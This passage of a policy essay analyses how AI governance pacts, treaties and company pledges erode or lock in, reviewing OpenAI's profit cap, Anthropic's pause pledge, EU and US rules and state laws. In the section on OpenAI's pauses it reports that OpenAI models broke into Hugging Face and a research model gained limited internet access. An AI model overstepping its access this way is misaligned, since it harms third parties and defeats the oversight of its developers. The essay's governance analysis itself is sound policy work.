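| 4 | 7 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 8 | the pact has failed | 12.9 |
| 10 | 10 | – | 16.5 |
| 20 | 15 | – | 16.5 |
| 24 | 17 | – | the pact has failed |

Without better inspection, the pact fails after a year and a half. With it, the pact grows safer for two and a half years, then weakens, and fails after six years. Greif describes this life cycle, but nobody knows the real numbers. It could easily turn out that inspection never catches up, or that the prize stops growing and the pact lasts.

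Some current proposals would build up this kind of inspection. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the principles for legislation in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) include evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems largely by themselves. Evaluators who are there daily would keep learning even in years when nobody broke the rules. They might also carry methods from one company to another, which would help the followers catch up.

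Developers outside the pact threaten it by catching up, because members then gain less from holding back. If d is 50% and the reward for restraint is 3, the pact survives any prize up to 12. If competition from outsiders cuts that reward to 2, the limit falls to 6.5. The pact itself may be only partly responsible for outsiders catching up. Slower leaders are easier to catch, but outsiders who learn mainly by copying them would slow down too.

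The pact could also lose supporters because of whom it favours. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. Limiting every company's speed tends to keep the leader ahead. On Jack Knight's view of institutions, it would therefore be unsurprising for the leader to sponsor the pact and for the companies behind it to be reluctant members. For the same reason, the leader might lose interest if others caught up.

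A more basic problem with treating the pact as a repeated game is that the other companies must still be able to retaliate when they discover a breach. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might quickly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If a company needs four months of secret work to reach that point and inspectors take six months to catch a breach, the threat of a race won't deter it, even if inspectors are certain to find out eventually, because it will already have superintelligence by then.

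If every company knew exactly when a breach would become decisive, the pact would also have a known last round. Each company would plan to break the pact just before the others did, as the families in the valley did once both foresaw the collapse. Uncertainty about the date might help the pact survive, but it would also make the last chance to strengthen the pact easier to miss.

### Arrangements designed to be temporary

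MacAskill and Hadshar propose that governments deal with this uncertainty by making the first arrangement explicitly temporary. Their model is Intelsat, which governments set up within two years by starting with a small group and leaving hard questions for later. A temporary arrangement would also give people time to think about how to govern a world with AGI, and they could use AGI to help.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project unless the project gave permission. They would have to agree on definitive terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

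But whoever gained most from the interim terms might be able to block the next ones. The draft treaty gives the United States 52% of the equity, and votes are proportional to equity. Amending the treaty takes two thirds of the votes. The other members have at most 48%, so they can't amend it without American consent.

The voting rule could let the United States change the terms alone. Companies may buy up to 23% of the equity but get no votes for it. If they bought all of it, and only the remaining 77% counted, the American stake of 52% would carry 67.5% of the votes, just over the two thirds needed. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also require the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty leaves that requirement out. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, and governments could fix this one, for example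 by giving each country one vote on the definitive terms, as Intelsat did.

A better voting rule wouldn't help much if the United States no longer needed the other members. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States had reason to accept worse terms later in return for a quick start. Suppose a leading country is offered permanent terms worth 6 a year. It will accept them if going it alone would by then bring only 4, but refuse if it would bring 20, whatever it promised at the beginning. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance grows. They also leave open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member with a decisive advantage.

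To protect the other members, the 2026 plan would put half the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for all of them. The project would also encrypt its models, if technically possible, and split them up so that at least six of the nine founders had to agree before anyone could use them unencrypted. Unlike an expiry date, these safeguards give the weaker members a way to penalise refusal. They would become ineffective if the strongest member could build an equally good model elsewhere.

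### Before or after the power to revise has gone

Lock-in can follow erosion. An early pact may weaken within a few years, and whatever replaces it may gain the means to last. So it matters a great deal whether people revise the early arrangements while several groups can still insist on changes, or only after one group can ignore the rest. MacAskill and Hadshar write that once the first project is far enough ahead, it would hand power back only if it chose to.

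A review after five years could come in time or too late, depending on how fast AI progresses. Suppose the leading country is 1.2 times as powerful as the other members combined, and the others can force it to renegotiate until the ratio reaches 4, because until then it still needs their chips and engineers. If the ratio doubles every four years, the others have about seven years, so the review comes in time. If it doubles every year, they have about 21 months, and the review comes too late. The draft treaty's five years would start only once developers had built AGI, which is when MacAskill expects progress to become explosive.

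MacAskill also warns that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to make an arrangement permanent, because a group that is secure for a few years may use that time to become more secure. If so, people may not recognise their last good chance to revise the arrangement. Someone who expects slow progress, or who thinks rivals will usually catch up, has less reason to worry about this. On that view, AI arrangements would face the same pressures as coffee quotas and constitutions, and people would have many chances to correct them.

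Negotiators who don't know how fast AI will progress could schedule the first review early, or tie it to a warning sign that comes before AGI, such as AI doing most of the research at the leading companies. Either choice would do little harm if progress turned out to be slow. If they used a warning sign, they would need evaluators who could confirm it, since a leading company would have a strong incentive to deny it.

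The technology that makes lock-in possible might also make a promise to renegotiate believable. In the kingdom example, the elite refused a limited monarchy because the middle class couldn't commit to stopping there. MacAskill suggests that AGI-enforced treaties need not last indefinitely, and it seems to follow that the same systems could hold even the strongest member to an expiry date or a future vote. But the other members would have to build and check those systems while the strongest still needed their cooperation.

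## What has happened to AI arrangements made since 2023

No AI arrangement looks permanent so far. Companies and governments have rewritten, dropped or gone beyond most of the important ones within three years. OpenAI's cap on investors' profits is older than the rest, but it ended in the same period.

| Arrangement | Began | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap on profits | 2019 | OpenAI removed it in October 2025 | Competition for investors |
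| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 | A pause became more likely, and rivals made it more costly |
| President Biden's AI order | October 2023 | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 | An election |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | OpenAI paused some work under it in August 2026, then rewrote its rules | A clause written in advance |
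| EU rules on high-risk AI | 2024 | The EU postponed them in July 2026 | Politics and late technical standards |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No major change yet | – |
| US voluntary framework | June 2026 | Developers found it hard to refuse within weeks | The government's other powers |

### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but stayed under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

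The cap ended on 28 October 2025, when the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit still controlled the company and held shares worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received a 27% stake, and according to Fortune (2025) the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on capital.

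OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in May 2025 that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. On this account, the cap stopped making sense because more rivals were seeking the same investors' money. Investors also pressed for the change directly. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years.

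Outside competition seems to explain the end of the capped structure better than self-undermining does. The structure may have contributed to its own end, because it raised the money to build ChatGPT, whose success drew rivals into the field. But those rivals would have come whatever the legal form of the company that launched ChatGPT.

There is a stronger case that the structure undermined the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned. Many employees held stakes in the company and were about to sell some of them at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. The profit-making arm had created a large group who stood to lose if the nonprofit used its power. They also had other reasons to object, including loyalty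 to Altman and the board's failure to explain its decision.

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. Built In's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Era Begins. Can It Stay True to Its Mission?* reports that OpenAI changed course after a fierce backlash. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, approved the later version.

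The new deal also replaced a clause before anything had triggered it. Microsoft's earlier licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been achieved. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including AGI models, and an independent panel must verify any claim to have built AGI. A built-in revision gives little protection if the parties can renegotiate it before it takes effect.

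### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required a matching level of safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic pledged to pause development and release if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. It dropped this pledge in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which described the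 highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

A later version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives more weight to what rivals do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An Anthropic executive made the same point to TIME, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

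Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition is met.

A promise to pause can become unattractive even if rivals do nothing new. Suppose the promise brings a company goodwill worth 2 a year, and the company would lose 40 from a year-long pause. If it sees a 2% chance of having to pause in the coming year, its expected loss is 0.8, so it keeps the promise. Once the chance passes 5%, the expected loss exceeds the value of the goodwill. If rivals catch up and the company would lose 80 from a pause, that threshold falls to 2.5%.

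Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He didn't think the company could meet the safeguards those thresholds required by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Anthropic says it chose to change the policy before reaching them.

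The policy also weakened itself, because it depended on honest testing but gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that such a declaration would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky says the old requirements were harming the company's assessment of risk.

But the policy had reinforcing effects too. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and governments in California, New York and the EU drew on these frameworks when writing laws. If anything, this should have reduced the competitive disadvantage of restraint, since rivals were now accepting some of the same burdens. Competition would have been just as fierce without Anthropic's policy, so most of the disadvantage of pausing came from outside the policy.

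Critics offer a simpler explanation, that the pledge never bound Anthropic to anything. One person replying to Karnofsky's post argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. The procedure for changing the policy supports this argument. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust set up to protect the company's public mission. Nobody outside can block a change. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that he had been right to call the policy empty, and a reader asked where he had said so beforehand.

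Other critics were angrier because they had believed the pledge. One wrote that people had made career decisions because of it, and another wrote that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described it to them as binding. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal.

The old policy had an escape clause. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended it to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could have waited and used this clause, but Williams and Freund think doing so would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little risk. They prefer an open change to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also worry that other companies will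 copy the weaker pledge without the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced with it.

The pledge probably wasn't self-enforcing in the situation it was meant for. It was easy to keep in 2023 because no model was near the higher thresholds, and two and a half years of compliance showed very little about what Anthropic would do when a model got near them.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, had a similar clause, which committed the company to pausing development at the "Critical" risk level while it worked out further protections. OpenAI acted on it, announcing in August 2026 that it had paused some of its work for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had judged an unreleased model called Astra to be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk.

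The clause may not have been enough by itself to make OpenAI pause. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but that the break-in had underscored the urgency. A company facing a public scandal might have paused even without the clause.

The pause is still some evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible, because OpenAI stopped some work while its rivals carried on. Anthropic, which had dropped its own pledge six months earlier, argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But OpenAI's pause lasted only two weeks. In the example above, a company that loses 40 by pausing for a year would lose about 1.5 by pausing for two weeks, which is less than the value of the goodwill it protects. Karnofsky had predicted that no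 leading company would pause for a significant time because of such a policy, and this episode does little to refute that prediction.

By then, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical. The company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, the company described new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They require evidence-based arguments for safety and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

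The new safeguards add an expense to restraint that will outlast either pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving toward stock market listings. Shareholders would then pay for the monitoring every day, whether or not it caught anything.

### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI by the risk it poses. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

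The Act's review clauses, as adopted, require the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and to review the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The postponement came before the first full review. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it went through the ordinary lawmaking process.

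The high-risk rules had never applied, so they can't have undermined themselves by working. But companies could foresee the costs and had time to complain before paying them. The Act also depended on detailed technical standards that weren't ready, and some governments had not yet chosen authorities to enforce it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists the regulatory burden and acknowledged implementation problems among the reasons for the change.

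Late standards would justify a delay under any government, but the talk of protecting Europe's competitiveness suggests that politics mattered too. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. In Raposo's view, the Act still regulates too much, and the same complaints are likely to return before the new deadlines.

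The Omnibus loosened the Act but also added bans to it. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that the Omnibus banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. These additions suggest that the campaign behind the Omnibus was not purely deregulatory.

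The delay may weaken the Act's own review. If the review date of August 2029 stands, the Commission will have 20 months of experience with the rules for stand-alone systems, instead of the three years originally planned.

### Washington's voluntary framework

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. President Donald Trump rescinded the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). The order's effects do not explain its repeal, since Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign.

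On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that directs agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

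Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them until July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared it for a wider launch in July. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it.

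In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner's fuller piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one. A company that has watched a rival lose its best models for almost three weeks has good reason to agree when the government asks for a delay. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different political position.

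Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order was not a change of approach, because the administration has long preferred broad discretion to ordinary rules. If so, officials never intended to rely on voluntary participation, so the framework did not change in kind after June.

The framework was hard to refuse because of export control law, which existed before the order. The administration could still have restricted Anthropic's models without the order, but the framework might have stayed voluntary if there had been no export controls. The main cause therefore lay outside the arrangement, by the counterfactual test. The order has no expiry date or scheduled review, but a later president could revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

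### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. New York's law changed before taking effect, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's.

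SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. A fixed threshold like this can go out of date quickly. If developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train now will be matched next year by one that takes 10²⁶ and falls outside the law. Most of that progress would happen without SB 53, although the law gives developers a reason to stay just under the threshold.

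California's legislators expected this problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions. But the department can only recommend changes, so the old number stays in force unless the legislature acts.

Developers must also review their own frameworks every year and publish their reasons for any major change. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Keeping voluntary promises in a different document probably makes them easier to rewrite, since a company can drop one without changing the document that regulators read.

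### What three years can show

The erosion Greif and Laitin describe is slow and unnoticed, and three years is too short a time to look for it. Most of the changes so far fit calculated reform and ordinary politics better than this erosion, because they were quick and the people who made them usually explained them in public.

Frequent revision now is also weak evidence of whether people will be able to revise later arrangements. Suppose an arrangement has a 40% chance of revision in each of its first three years, and so a 78% chance of at least one revision in that time. If the yearly chance stays at 40%, another revision is almost certain eventually. If it instead halves every year from then on, to 20%, 10% and so on, there is a 65% chance that nobody will revise the arrangement again. The first three years would look the same in both cases, and the arguments about lock-in concern the second.

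Anthropic's board rewrote the company's pledge, OpenAI rewrote its own framework, and a president revoked his predecessor's order. In each case, the people in charge changed the rules, which they could also do in a world heading for lock-in. The fight over OpenAI's nonprofit is more encouraging because outsiders helped make a leading developer accept terms it had not wanted. The attorneys general could do this because OpenAI still needed their approval.
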